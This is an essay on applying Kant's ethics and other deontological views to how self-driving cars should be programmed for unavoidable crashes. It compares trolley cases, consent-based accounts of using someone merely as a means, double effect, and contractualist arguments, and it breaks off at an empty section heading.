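# Kantian and Deontological Constraints on Machine Decisions in Unavoidable Accidents

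## The accident problem and the parts of Kant's ethics applied to it

In the ethics of self-driving cars, an unavoidable accident is a situation where every available manoeuvre risks harming someone. In the standard example, the Swerve case, a car will hit five people if it stays in its lane and one person if it swerves. One view is that the car should do whatever causes the least harm. Another draws on the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that certain ways of treating a person are wrong even when they would benefit many others.

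A human driver in the Swerve case would react before thinking. The car cannot hand control back to a person in the last second because human reaction times are often too slow, as Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. Someone therefore has to prepare the response beforehand. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, separates two decisions that coincide for a human driver. The car works out in the moment what it will do, but its designers decide what it should do before the first production model leaves the factory. The designers cannot claim the leniency that the law shows, to some extent, to a driver who had no time to think. Their choice also applies to every car of the same design, so a manufacturer that programs a swerve adopts a standing policy towards people it will never identify. This is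 one reason Kant's ethics looks relevant, since Kant assessed the principles behind acts and asked whether everyone could follow them.

The software chooses a manoeuvre in stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners supply measurements, and perception software turns these into a list of objects, each with an estimated position, speed and type, such as cyclist or lorry. Prediction software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The motion planner then generates candidate paths for the car itself, discards those that the road or the tyres do not allow, and gives each remaining path a penalty score for such things as collision risk, passenger discomfort and slow progress towards the destination. It picks the path with the lowest score, a controller converts that path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats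 several times a second. In some newer designs, one trained neural network covers several of these stages, and there may be no explicit list of penalties to inspect. The same cycle runs on an empty road and in the last second before a crash, so a moral rule can affect the outcome only if engineers build it into the cycle, whether as a limit on acceptable paths, as a penalty, or through training.

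### Consequentialism, deontology and constraints

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures consequences by happiness and suffering. In a crash, the simplest consequentialist policy is harm minimisation, which means choosing the manoeuvre with the least expected harm, whoever suffers it. In the Swerve case, this means swerving if the risks to each person are about equal.

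Deontology is the view that the rightness of an act depends at least partly on what kind of act it is, for example whether it breaks a promise or violates a duty. Deontologists can give weight to consequences, but most also accept constraints, which set them apart. A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would lead to less harm overall. The usual example is a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon may not do this, although four more people would be alive afterwards. Some deontologists treat such rules as absolute, while others let them give way when enough lives are at stake.

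Engineers also use the word "constraint", but not always in the deontologist's sense. A hard constraint on a motion planner is a condition every acceptable path must meet, whatever the gains from breaking it. A soft constraint is a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Engineers can also rank considerations in lexical priority, so that a lower one counts only between options tied on every higher one. A soft constraint against hitting pedestrians on the pavement is closer to harm minimisation with adjusted weights than to a constraint in the strict deontological sense.

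### Kant's two formulas

The main source is Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Scholars cite it by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition of Kant's works, so 4:421 means volume 4, page 421. Kant claimed that morality rests on a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which binds people regardless of what they want. He stated it in several versions, two of which dominate the discussion of crashes.

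The Formula of Universal Law (4:421) requires a person to act only on a maxim through which they can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". A maxim is the principle a person acts on, of the form "I will do this act for this purpose". Because a maxim includes a purpose, two drivers who swerve in the same way may act on different maxims, one swerving to spare a crowd and the other to protect the car's paintwork. Kant's examples show two ways a maxim can fail. Someone who borrows money on a false promise relies on a practice that would collapse if everybody did the same, because nobody would believe such promises. Someone who never helps others could live in a world where everybody behaved that way, but could not rationally want that world, because they too will sometimes need help.

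These two failures correspond to two classes of duty. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, rules out particular acts and leaves no discretion. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a goal, such as the welfare of others, but leaves latitude over when, how and how much to do for it. On a common reading, pursuing an imperfect duty never justifies breaching a perfect one. If the duty not to kill the one person in the Swerve case is perfect and the duty to rescue the five is imperfect, it follows that the car must not swerve. But this may not describe the case correctly, because a car that stays in its lane also kills people.

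The Formula of Humanity, at 4:429, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity Kant meant the capacity to set goals and to act for reasons. The word "merely" allows people to use one another as means, provided they also treat one another as ends. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home but does not wrong the driver, who has agreed to the trip and has their own reasons for making it. Nobody agrees to a collision, so a separate argument is needed to establish what counts as using someone in one.

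Kant supported this demand with a contrast between price and dignity (4:434). Something with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant attributed dignity to persons. A planner that assigns a cost to each possible victim and adds up the costs appears to treat people as things with a price. But the contrast does not settle which way the car should steer, because all six people in the Swerve case have dignity and the car will hit at least one of them.

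### The trolley cases

Most discussion of constraints in crashes borrows its examples from an older philosophical literature about runaway trams. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) introduced the Driver case, in which the driver of a runaway tram, or trolley in American usage, can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto another where there is one. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who could prevent deadly riots by having an innocent person executed, which most people think the judge may not do. The numbers of lives at stake are similar in the two cases, so something else must explain why people judge them differently.

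Foot's explanation relied on the distinction between negative duties not to harm people and positive duties to help them. She considered negative duties stricter. The judge would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver may choose the lesser harm.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found a case that this explanation does not seem to fit. In her Bystander case, from a 1985 article, a passer-by is standing next to a switch. The trolley will kill five people, whom the bystander has not harmed, unless the bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. On Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone, yet Thomson judged that throwing it was permissible. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its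 path. This seems wrong to most people, although it also kills one person and saves five. Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of why people judge such cases so differently when the numbers killed and saved are the same.

Thomson's Loop case makes the puzzle harder. It resembles Bystander, except that the side track curves round and rejoins the main track beyond the five. One person on the loop is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the loop were empty, the trolley would go round it and kill the five from the other direction. The rescue therefore depends on the trolley hitting that person, as it does in Footbridge. But the bystander only throws a switch, and she could not believe that an extra length of track made a major moral difference.

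In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair apply the comparison between Bystander and Footbridge to self-driving cars. According to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review article on the book, they treat a car that swerves away from a larger group as the counterpart of Bystander. For Footbridge they devised the Microcar case, in which the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches a red light with five pedestrians in its way. The only way to save them is to redirect a small self-driving car, with one passenger inside, into the path of the runaway car. The collision stops the runaway car but kills the passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that swerving is permissible and that sacrificing the passenger is not.

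Two distinctions are often used to explain such verdicts. Under the doctrine of double effect, harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. Its supporters point out that the man's fall in Footbridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death in Bystander contributes nothing to the rescue.

The distinction between doing and allowing separates causing harm from failing to prevent it. People who rely on it hold that killing someone is harder to justify than letting someone die. Foot's two kinds of duty are based on the same idea.

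Neither distinction has won general agreement, and even the verdicts are less settled than they seem. Hölzer observes that Paulo and Kirchmair rely on the contrast between Bystander and Footbridge while admitting that no explanation of it has convinced many philosophers. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that Thomson came to believe she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, which implies that the bystander may not throw the switch. Anyone who defends swerving by analogy with Bystander is therefore relying on a judgement that Thomson, who devised the case, later withdrew.

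### The debate since 2014

According to Nyholm, law reviews began publishing articles on crash decisions by self-driving cars a few years before the first papers appeared in philosophy and ethics journals in 2014. The most systematic survey of the later literature is Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues (2023), *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles*. Poszler included it in her 2024 dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, which also gives the details of the search. The team searched four databases in July 2023 and found 715 distinct items, of which 77 dealt with the use of ethical theories in a vehicle's decisions. Tracing citations forwards and backwards added 24 more, bringing the total to 101. The earliest dated from 2014. Engineering and transport accounted for 29 of the publications, and ethics and philosophy for 25.

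The review treats deontology as one of five normative theories, alongside consequentialism, virtue ethics, contractualism (which derives principles from a hypothetical agreement) and risk ethics (which concerns how to distribute risks fairly). The category is broad. Poszler includes Kant's categorical imperative and his ban on using people merely as means, but also Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, traffic law, keeping to a planned path, sparing people who were not involved, and doing nothing. By this definition, a car that stays in its lane because its software contains a lane-keeping rule is deontological, even if nothing about it is Kantian. Most of the arguments for and against deontology in the literature are about rules in general. Supporters value fixed priorities because people can understand and predict them, and because a car that follows them does not trade one person's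 interests against another's. Critics reply that rules are too rigid and ignore the details of a situation.

Nineteen of the 101 publications in the review gave a concrete technical proposal, such as a function or an algorithm, and all nineteen combined two or more theories. In one example Poszler gives, Gerdes and Thornton used important moral rules as constraints and weighed the remaining options by their costs. The review's own model likewise ranks paths with a cost function and uses rules and risk thresholds to restrict which paths it may consider. Engineers, then, have mostly used deontology to limit an optimiser. Philosophers had not given them much else to build on. When Nyholm surveyed the field in 2018, he found very few articles that openly adopted one traditional theory and applied it to crashes, and the two main exceptions he named were contractualist.

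### Are the cases realistic?

Many engineers and some philosophers think trolley cases are the wrong examples to start from, because they offer two options with certain results and real roads do not. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and that a car fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control needed to choose. Real crashes lend the objection some support. Nyholm recounts that in May 2016 a man died when his Tesla, running on its "autopilot" system, hit a white lorry. The car's sensors had not detected the lorry, so the car was not choosing between victims.

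Davnall argues from the physics of braking that the car should always brake and keep straight. If it cannot stop in time, any swerve that avoids the obstacle must be sharp for the car's speed and may make it lose control. On a street so crowded that every path leads to a collision, a car out of control is far more dangerous than one braking in a straight line. The car will seldom have the detailed information about its surroundings needed to determine that swerving is worth the extra danger. The argument covers a single well-maintained vehicle whose possible collisions are with things other than road vehicles. It therefore applies to the Swerve case, where the car would brake towards the five, but not to the Microcar case, which involves two vehicles and a brake failure. Hölzer also wants regulation to make braking the default. He adds that a car able to drive itself in one environment may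 not cope in another, a limit he thinks Paulo and Kirchmair overlook.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts for the sake of argument that no car will ever face a trolley case, but argues that such cases still matter. The opposing view assumes that a type of case matters to the design of cars only if cars will encounter it. Keeling thinks this assumption is false and draws an analogy with the ideal gas law. No ideal gas exists, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other in many real gases. Similarly, an artificial case removes distractions so that one can see which features of an act affect whether it is permissible.

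Keeling gives an example closer to traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car nearby can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. If only harm mattered, the car would be required to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible, and infers that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. Real manoeuvres can involve this difference even when their results are uncertain. The inference depends on the intuition that braking is permissible, which a convinced consequentialist may reject.

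Keeling handles uncertainty with standard decision theory. Suppose a car is unsure which of several possible situations, ω₁ to ωₙ, it is in. For each available act it can multiply the moral value of the outcome in each situation, u(xᵢ), by its degree of belief that the situation is the actual one, cr(ωᵢ), and choose the act with the highest sum:

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Trolley cases can help with u, which measures how good or bad an outcome is, but not with the beliefs. The value of u can depend on whether the car killed a person or let them die. Keeling argues that nobody can maximise expected value before deciding what is valuable.

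Davnall, whose article appeared a few weeks later, rejects that division of labour. She uses an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city considers building a sports stadium. Construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The dispute is about how much to spend on safety, not whether to exchange a life for entertainment, and the risk is part of the moral question from the start. If she is right, a verdict about certain death does not automatically carry over to a manoeuvre with a two per cent chance of killing someone. Keeling's case for the relevance of trolley examples still holds, since he needs only the weaker claim that the features they isolate matter to some degree when outcomes are uncertain, though the examples cannot establish how much.

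Some proposed algorithms take a trolley-style case as input and return the permitted manoeuvres. Keeling concedes that the practical objection to them is decisive. A car cannot be sure how many people a collision will involve, let alone know each person's chance of survival, and explicit rules fit poorly with systems that learn their behaviour from data. He instead defends an account of which features make a manoeuvre right or wrong, for engineers and philosophers to use together during design. The software itself does not have to reason in those terms.

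## Who is used merely as a means in a crash

The Formula of Humanity forbids using a person merely as a means, so it can rule out a manoeuvre on that ground only if the manoeuvre involves using somebody. In the Swerve case, the car turns away from five people and hits one who never agreed to it. Whether the car's designers use that person merely as a means depends on what makes someone a means to another's purpose, and on what Kant's word "merely" adds.

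### What makes someone a means

Thomson proposed a causal test in her 1985 article. She suggested that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. In Footbridge, the rescue fails without the large man, whereas in Bystander, turning the trolley would still save the five if the worker on the side track vanished.

The Swerve case works like Bystander. If the one pedestrian were not there, swerving would still save the five and would kill nobody. The pedestrian's presence contributes nothing to the rescue, so the ban on using people merely as means does not by itself forbid the car to swerve.

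Thomson thought her test raised a problem for Kantians. The rescue in Loop depends on the heavy man on the side track, just as the rescue in Footbridge depends on the man who is pushed, yet she judged that the bystander in Loop may turn the trolley. If she was right, using someone merely as a means cannot be what makes Footbridge wrong. The American philosopher Samuel Kerstein disagrees, holding that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong too.

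Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, doubts that Kerstein's reply will satisfy anyone who shares Thomson's puzzlement. She adds a drawbridge to the stretch of track between the man and the five. The case is Loop when the bridge is down, but in effect Bystander when it is up, because the trolley could then never reach the five by that route. Anyone who condemns turning the trolley in Loop but not in Bystander has to say that the wrongness of turning it depends on the bridge's position, even though the man's body stops the trolley before it reaches the bridge.

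Kleingeld looks instead at the agent's own reasoning. An agent uses a person as a means if she has an end, believes she can reach or further it by using that person, and uses the person for that purpose. Kant's examples support this approach, since they describe what the agent "has in mind" or wants. A bystander in Loop may simply want to get the trolley away from the five, so *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* concludes that she need not be using the man merely as a means. Kleingeld claims only to explain how Bystander differs from Footbridge, and she does not settle whether turning the trolley is permissible. She also says that Thomson's argument from Loop is widely considered convincing, but Kahn, in *Kantian Trolleyology*, finds no evidence of this. In the literature he knows, authors seem to ignore the argument more often than they endorse it.

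The two tests can give different results. Suppose a car swerves away from five people onto a slope that leads back towards them, and it stops only because it hits a pedestrian its sensors missed. The rescue depended on the pedestrian, but nobody planned to use him. If the car had detected him and its designers had wanted it to take that path because his body would stop it, they would have used him as a means by either test.

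A third possibility is that a motion planner minimising expected harm selects a path on which hitting one person slows the car before it reaches others, even though no engineer wrote a rule for using people this way. It is then unclear whose reasoning to examine when applying Kleingeld's test. The causal test is easier to apply, because engineers can remove the person from a simulation and see whether the others fare worse.

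### What "merely" adds

Kant thought that someone who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly consent" to what the borrower is doing. Most interpreters therefore explain "merely" in terms of consent, but they disagree about what kind of consent matters and what the person has to consent to. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* compares the main answers.

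Onora O'Neill's test in *Constructions of Reason* (1989) is whether the other person could also adopt the agent's maxim, and she applies it to everyone the act affects. Kleingeld objects that the test then covers people who are not being used. If someone whose maxim is never to help others watches a stranger drown, the stranger cannot accept that maxim, but he is not using the stranger for anything. Kant himself denied that such a person uses anyone merely as a means.

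Christine Korsgaard, in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1996), asks whether the nature of the act makes consent impossible. A lender who sees through a false promise can only pretend to accept it as a promise. Kleingeld objects that violence often leaves consent possible, since a very altruistic person could agree to die so that surgeons could give his organs to five others. By Korsgaard's test, a surgeon who kills an unwilling patient for his organs would therefore not be using him merely as a means. Korsgaard could reply with another of her claims, that people cannot assent to something when they have no chance to do so.

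Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), read Kant's remark about consent as a ban on treating people in ways they could not rationally consent to. He argued that the man in Footbridge could rationally consent to die, since four more people would live, and he counted this against the principle. Kleingeld replies that Kant never justifies killing or theft by arguing that the victim could rationally agree to it.

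Parfit explained "merely as a means" through the agent's attitude. An agent treats someone merely as a means by using them while regarding them as a tool, to be handled in whatever way best serves the agent's aims. If a moral belief or concern for the other person limits the agent's conduct in an important enough way, the agent is not treating them merely as a means. Parfit described a gangster who regards the man selling him coffee as he would a vending machine, and who would rob him if it were worth the trouble. The gangster does nothing wrong in buying and paying for his coffee, so Parfit inferred that a bad attitude does not make an act wrong. He also thought that if harming someone as a means is wrong, a decent attitude does not make it right.

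Kleingeld defends an actual-consent account of using someone merely as a means. On the simplest version of this account, an agent uses a person merely as a means if that person has not in fact agreed to be used. To show the problem with this version, Kleingeld describes a dictator who subjects members of an ethnic group to dangerous medical experiments. One victim, a utilitarian, genuinely consents because the results will help so many others. The dictator does not care whether he consents, and it would be odd to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means. Kleingeld therefore proposes that an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if she uses that person for her ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the person's genuine consent to being used in that particular way for that end. By this definition, the dictator uses all her victims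 merely as means, including the one who consents.

Kerstein's account in *How to Treat Persons* (2013) combines consent with shared ends. Roughly, an agent uses someone merely as a means if she could reasonably see that the person cannot prevent the use by refusing and could not rationally share her end in using them.

Some Kantians think consent alone cannot settle whether someone is used merely as a means. Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that only some of the duties people owe each other depend on consent, and that where a duty does not, an agent can use someone merely as a means even with that person's agreement. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends her actual-consent reading against critics.

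Nobody can ask for consent in the last second before a crash, so lack of consent does little to distinguish one crash from another. Most of the disagreement is about whether the designers use the person at all. Owners and passengers are partial exceptions because they could agree in advance. But Kleingeld requires consent to a particular use for a particular end, which is much more than accepting a manufacturer's terms of service.

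### Five cases compared

*Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016), a law review article on crash algorithms, discusses two further cases that help to test these accounts. In the Tunnel Problem, devised by Jason Millar, a child trips and falls in front of a car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel. The car can either hit the child or drive into the wall and kill its passenger. In the Motorcycle Problem, the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Gurney cites official American figures showing that helmets cut the risk of death by at least 22 per cent and of brain injury by at least 41 per cent. A car that minimises harm would therefore aim at the rider with the helmet.

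The table shows whether the designers, or the bystander in Loop, use the victim merely as a means. It assumes they want to save lives, care about everyone involved and have not made their plan conditional on anyone's consent. Kerstein and Kleingeld gave the verdicts on Loop themselves, and the other entries apply each account to the case.

| Case | O'Neill (shareable maxim) | Korsgaard (possible consent to the act) | Kleingeld (actual consent) | Kerstein (consent and shared ends) | Parfit (attitude) |
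|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | No, if the one can share the maxim | No | No | No | No |
| Microcar | Depends on the maxim | No | Only if the plan relies on the passenger as well as the car | Only if the plan relies on the passenger as well as the car | No |
| Loop | Depends on the maxim | No | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Passenger driven into a wall | No, if the passenger can share the maxim | No | No | No | No |
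| Helmeted rider | Yes, if the policy defeats itself | No | No | No | No |

Korsgaard's column follows Kleingeld's reading of her. If having no chance to refuse is enough to make consent impossible, the entry becomes "yes" in every case where the designers use someone. Parfit's column depends on the assumption that the designers have goodwill. Designers who saw the victims in Microcar or Loop as mere tools would fail his test even if they wrote exactly the same software, so his account is of little help to an engineer choosing between manoeuvres.

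The passenger in the Tunnel Problem is not a means to saving the child, because an empty car could turn into the wall just as well. Gurney reports a poll of readers of the robotics website Robohub in which 64 per cent wanted the car to hit the child. Of these, 32 per cent gave the child's fault as their reason and 33 per cent said that a car should favour its passengers. The sample is not representative, but these respondents' main reasons concerned responsibility and loyalty, not whether the car would be using anyone.

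The helmeted rider is not used as a means either, provided the car has to hit one of the two riders and the collision serves no purpose. If that rider were not there, the car could steer through the gap and hurt nobody. But if the car's brakes have failed and it needs something to stop it, a designer who picks a rider as the softest available barrier is using that rider as a means.

Gurney objects to targeting riders who wear helmets because it seems unfair to punish people for being careful. He adds that riders might stop wearing helmets, an argument he credits to rule utilitarians, who choose rules by their overall effects. Kantians can make a similar argument with the Formula of Universal Law. The policy works only while some riders wear helmets, and if every manufacturer adopted it, riders would have a reason to stop. O'Neill links using people to maxims that cannot be universal laws,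 so she may count the helmeted rider as used. The argument depends on how riders would respond, and they might keep wearing helmets, which would still protect them in every other kind of accident.

Hölzer notes that Paulo and Kirchmair themselves call Microcar "somewhat far-fetched". It also differs from Footbridge, where the man's body stops the trolley. In Microcar the small car stops the runaway, and an empty one would do the same unless the passenger's weight made the difference. The passenger is therefore not a means to saving the pedestrians on Thomson's causal test. He need not be one on Kleingeld's test either, because a designer could plan the collision without giving him any role in it. Sacrificing him may still be wrong, but the ban on using people explains why only if taking control of an occupied car counts as using the person inside.

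### How writers on crashes cite Kant

Popular accounts often state that Kant forbids swerving, and one system from 2026 codes "keep the lane" as the Kantian choice. Ryan (2015), in *Kant is my co-driver*, a column for *Times Higher Education*, describes the basic case, where someone can divert a tram from five people towards one. He writes that pure Kantians usually find it obvious that "you cannot sacrifice an innocent person as a means to an end", even to save five. He then asks what a self-driving car should do if it can either kill five pedestrians or crash into something and kill its own passenger.

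Ryan's claim is about what Kantians usually think, and he doesn't argue that diverting the tram uses the person on the other track. The description fits Footbridge better than his own case. Kantians also agree less readily than he suggests. *Kantian Trolleyology* examines six attempts to reconcile Kant's ethics with the trolley problem, by Paul Guyer, Kleingeld, Kerstein, Elke Elisabeth Schmidt, James Edwin Mahon and Allen Wood, and raises significant objections to each.

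Gurney is more cautious, although readers could easily cite him for the same conclusion. In his version of the trolley problem, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's safety system takes control and swerves, killing one person. He argues that killing violates the Formula of Universal Law, because if everybody killed, nobody would be left to do it. But he says only that the swerve "may" violate the Formula of Humanity. He thinks a surgeon who kills a healthy person for his organs clearly violates it, whereas the safety system's purpose is to save the five, and the one death is incidental to that purpose. He concludes that the Kantian answer is "murkier" than the utilitarian one.

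His argument from universal law is weaker, because a maxim includes a purpose and "killing" names only a kind of act. A designer's maxim might be "when a collision is unavoidable, I will steer towards the smaller group in order to spare the larger". Every manufacturer could adopt it without defeating its purpose. If the word "killing" were enough to condemn a manoeuvre, it would also condemn a self-driving car that stayed in its lane and killed five. Gurney accepts something like this for the Tunnel Problem, where he says that Kantianism provides no rule because someone dies either way. He also finds no Kantian answer to which motorcyclist the car should hit, and concludes that the software could not use Kant's moral theory alone.

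In one of Gurney's cases, a car's brakes fail in a car park, and it can stop by hitting a shop, a loaded shopping trolley or a pram with a baby in it. Here Gurney does argue that the car treats the baby merely as a means if it hits the pram to limit damage to itself. He is surely right that hitting the pram is wrong, but his reason has the same weakness as in Microcar, because an empty pram would stop the car just as well. Kant's contrast between price and dignity explains the wrong more simply, since the designers have put the value of a car's bodywork above a life.

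### Other Kantian reasons not to swerve

If the swerve does not use anyone, a Kantian who opposes it needs another reason, most obviously the strict duty not to kill. This duty has most force in Gurney's version, where a human driver is about to kill the five and the safety system would kill one person to prevent it. If the system left the driver in control, it would fail to prevent five deaths but would not cause any. In the ordinary Swerve case, the car kills someone on either path, so the duty favours staying in the lane only if a further rule gives special weight to leaving the car's course unchanged.

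In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:235–236), Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who saves his own life by pushing another, innocent man off a plank to his death. Kant denied that necessity gives him any right to do this, although he thought the courts could not punish it. The passage suggests that a car should not steer onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its own passenger from an oncoming lorry. It does not settle the Swerve case, because the shipwrecked man could let the other keep the plank and kill nobody, whereas the car in Swerve will kill someone whatever it does.

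Another possible reason to think swerving is wrong is Kant's claim that dignity has no equivalent. If nobody can add up the dignity of five people and compare the total with the dignity of one, designers cannot justify swerving by appealing to the larger total. But removing one argument for swerving does not make it wrong, and the same premise does not support staying in the lane. Whether the larger number can count without adding up dignity is a separate dispute.

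The Formula of Humanity also requires people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end". This could protect the one pedestrian even if nobody uses him, but only if the formula covers people whom the agent does not use. Kleingeld applies the words "never merely as a means" only to people whom the agent uses. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that the same limit would then apply to "as an end", so the formula would impose no positive duties towards anyone else. It proposes a wider wording to avoid this. If that wording is right, it covers the five as well as the one, and the designers still have to decide what treating all six as ends requires.

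### Harmful use and the problem of closeness

Philosophers outside the Kantian tradition have tried to describe harmful use without the word "merely". They often start from the doctrine of double effect, which faces a well-known problem in defining what counts as intended. Foot illustrated it in 1967 with a party of explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a large companion is stuck in its mouth. They could blow him up with dynamite and claim that they intended only to clear the opening, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought the explosion and the death were too close together for this to be a serious defence. The agent in Footbridge could make the same excuse, since he needs only the man's weight on the track and would be glad if the man survived. Defenders of the doctrine have to explain how close a harm must be to the plan before it counts as intended.

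Warren Quinn's 1989 article on double effect, *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, avoids part of the difficulty by focusing on what the agent intends for the victim. In what he called harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone in something to serve the agent's own purpose, and that involvement harms the person. The agent need not want the harm itself. The agent in Footbridge plainly intends the man to be in the trolley's path. The designers in the Swerve case intend nothing for the one pedestrian, and neither do designers who send a car towards the helmeted rider when it has to hit somebody.

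The difficulty returns in Microcar. The designers intend the small car to be in the collision, and they know the passenger will be in it too, but his involvement does not serve their purpose. One could reply that moving an occupied car is so close to moving its occupant that the designers must intend both. But the same reasoning applies when a car drives its own passenger into a wall, because there too the designers deliberately direct an occupied car into a fatal collision to save someone else. Anyone who condemns Microcar on this ground must therefore also condemn the wall case or find another difference between the two. One possible difference is that the passenger in the wall case is riding in the car that threatens the child, while the passenger in the small car had no part in the danger.

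Frances Kamm's account in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) separates the two cases more cleanly. In simplified form, her principle allows an agent to harm fewer people when the harm results from the greater good itself, or from an event that in the circumstances amounts to that good. It forbids harm that results from an event that is merely a causal step towards the good. Turning a trolley away from five people amounts to freeing them from the threat, and this turn also causes the death on the side track. In Microcar, the collision kills the passenger, and the pedestrians become safe only as a later effect of it. The principle therefore forbids the collision, whether or not the passenger was needed to save them. The principle does not forbid turning into the wall, because the child is out of danger as soon as the car turns away.

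In the Loop case, Kamm distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. The bystander turns the trolley to remove the threat it already poses to the five. She would have no reason to turn it if it were going to loop back and kill them anyway, so she acts because the man will stop it. Kamm denies that she acts in order to hit him. It is hard to see how anyone could establish which of these describes a design team that had studied the vehicle's path in simulation.

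Kamm's principle fits the five cases better than Quinn's, partly because she developed it by testing many variants of the trolley problem against her own judgements, so it is only as secure as those judgements. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009) that most people disapproved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but a majority approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by operating a switch. His body stops the trolley in both versions, so the ban on using people, Quinn's account and Kamm's principle all apply equally to both. A designer who programs a collision months in advance is more like the person at the switch than the person who pushes, so the common reaction to Footbridge is weak evidence about Microcar.

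## Where constraints and harm minimisation disagree

Defenders of a rule against swerving in the Swerve case must explain why people should accept a policy that makes each of them more likely to die. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller raised this challenge in a 2017 article, one of two contractualist proposals Nyholm found in the early literature on crashes. They argue from self-interest alone, without assuming that fewer deaths are morally better.

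### The argument from self-interest

Gogoll and Müller ask whether owners should choose their own settings. Hübner and White (2018) set out the reasoning in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. An owner can pick a car that protects its passengers above all, or one that minimises harm to everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's yearly risk of dying in a crash is 2 in a million if every car minimises harm and 3 in a million if every car protects its own passengers. An owner who switches to self-protection while everyone else minimises harm cuts their own risk to 1 in a million. An owner who keeps minimising harm after everyone else has switched faces a risk of 4 in a million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner is safer choosing self-protection whatever the others do, but when they all choose it, everyone's risk is 3 in a million instead of 2. Gogoll and Müller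 conclude that the law should impose one setting on all cars.

To decide which setting, they ask what a self-interested person would want without knowing their place in a future accident. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the Swerve case dies with probability 5/6 if the car keeps its lane and 1/6 if it swerves. All six have the same reason to agree to the swerve beforehand. The economist John Harsanyi had used an argument of this form in 1953 to defend utilitarianism. If a person has an equal chance, 1/N, of occupying each of N positions, and position i has utility Uᵢ, the person's expected utility is

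Σ (1/N) · Uᵢ = (Σ Uᵢ) / N

The right-hand side is the average utility of the N people, so a self-interested person who does not know their position will choose as an average utilitarian would.

The argument depends heavily on equal chances. Let p be the probability that a person caught up in such a crash is the one rather than among the five. Swerving kills them with probability p and staying in the lane kills them with probability 1 − p, so they should want the car to swerve only if p is below one half. If the five are passengers in the car and the one is on the pavement, p is 1 for someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a self-driving car. Harsanyi could set such knowledge aside because he imposed ignorance as a condition of fairness. Hübner and White say that Gogoll and Müller instead assume people really are ignorant of their chances, which many are not.

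Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that under harm minimisation a careful pedestrian can die because others were reckless, so people who are more careful than average may be safer if cars do not swerve. He adds that people have more reason to take care when their safety depends mainly on their own behaviour. A rule against swerving might therefore even reduce deaths, though he claims only that nobody can rule this out.

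Ignorance can also lead to rules other than harm minimisation. The other contractualist proposal, by Derek Leben, follows the political philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to whoever would be worst off. Suppose each of the five would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving a collision and the one would have a 30 per cent chance. Leben's rule would keep the car in its lane and hit the five, because the lowest chance of survival would then be 40 per cent instead of 30, although the expected number of deaths would be 3 instead of 0.7. Nyholm reports that Keeling disputes both Leben's interpretation of Rawls and his claim that this choice would be rational. Nyholm himself objects to both proposals. After a crash, people will want to know which moral value or principle justified it, and he thinks we should argue from such values directly instead of setting them aside at the start.

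*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* recommends that cars have no ethics settings, personal or compulsory, on the grounds that a car programmed to choose one life over another causes serious moral damage. But when a crash is unavoidable, the general control software of a car without these settings will still determine whom it hits, even if nobody considered the question.

### Protection for bystanders

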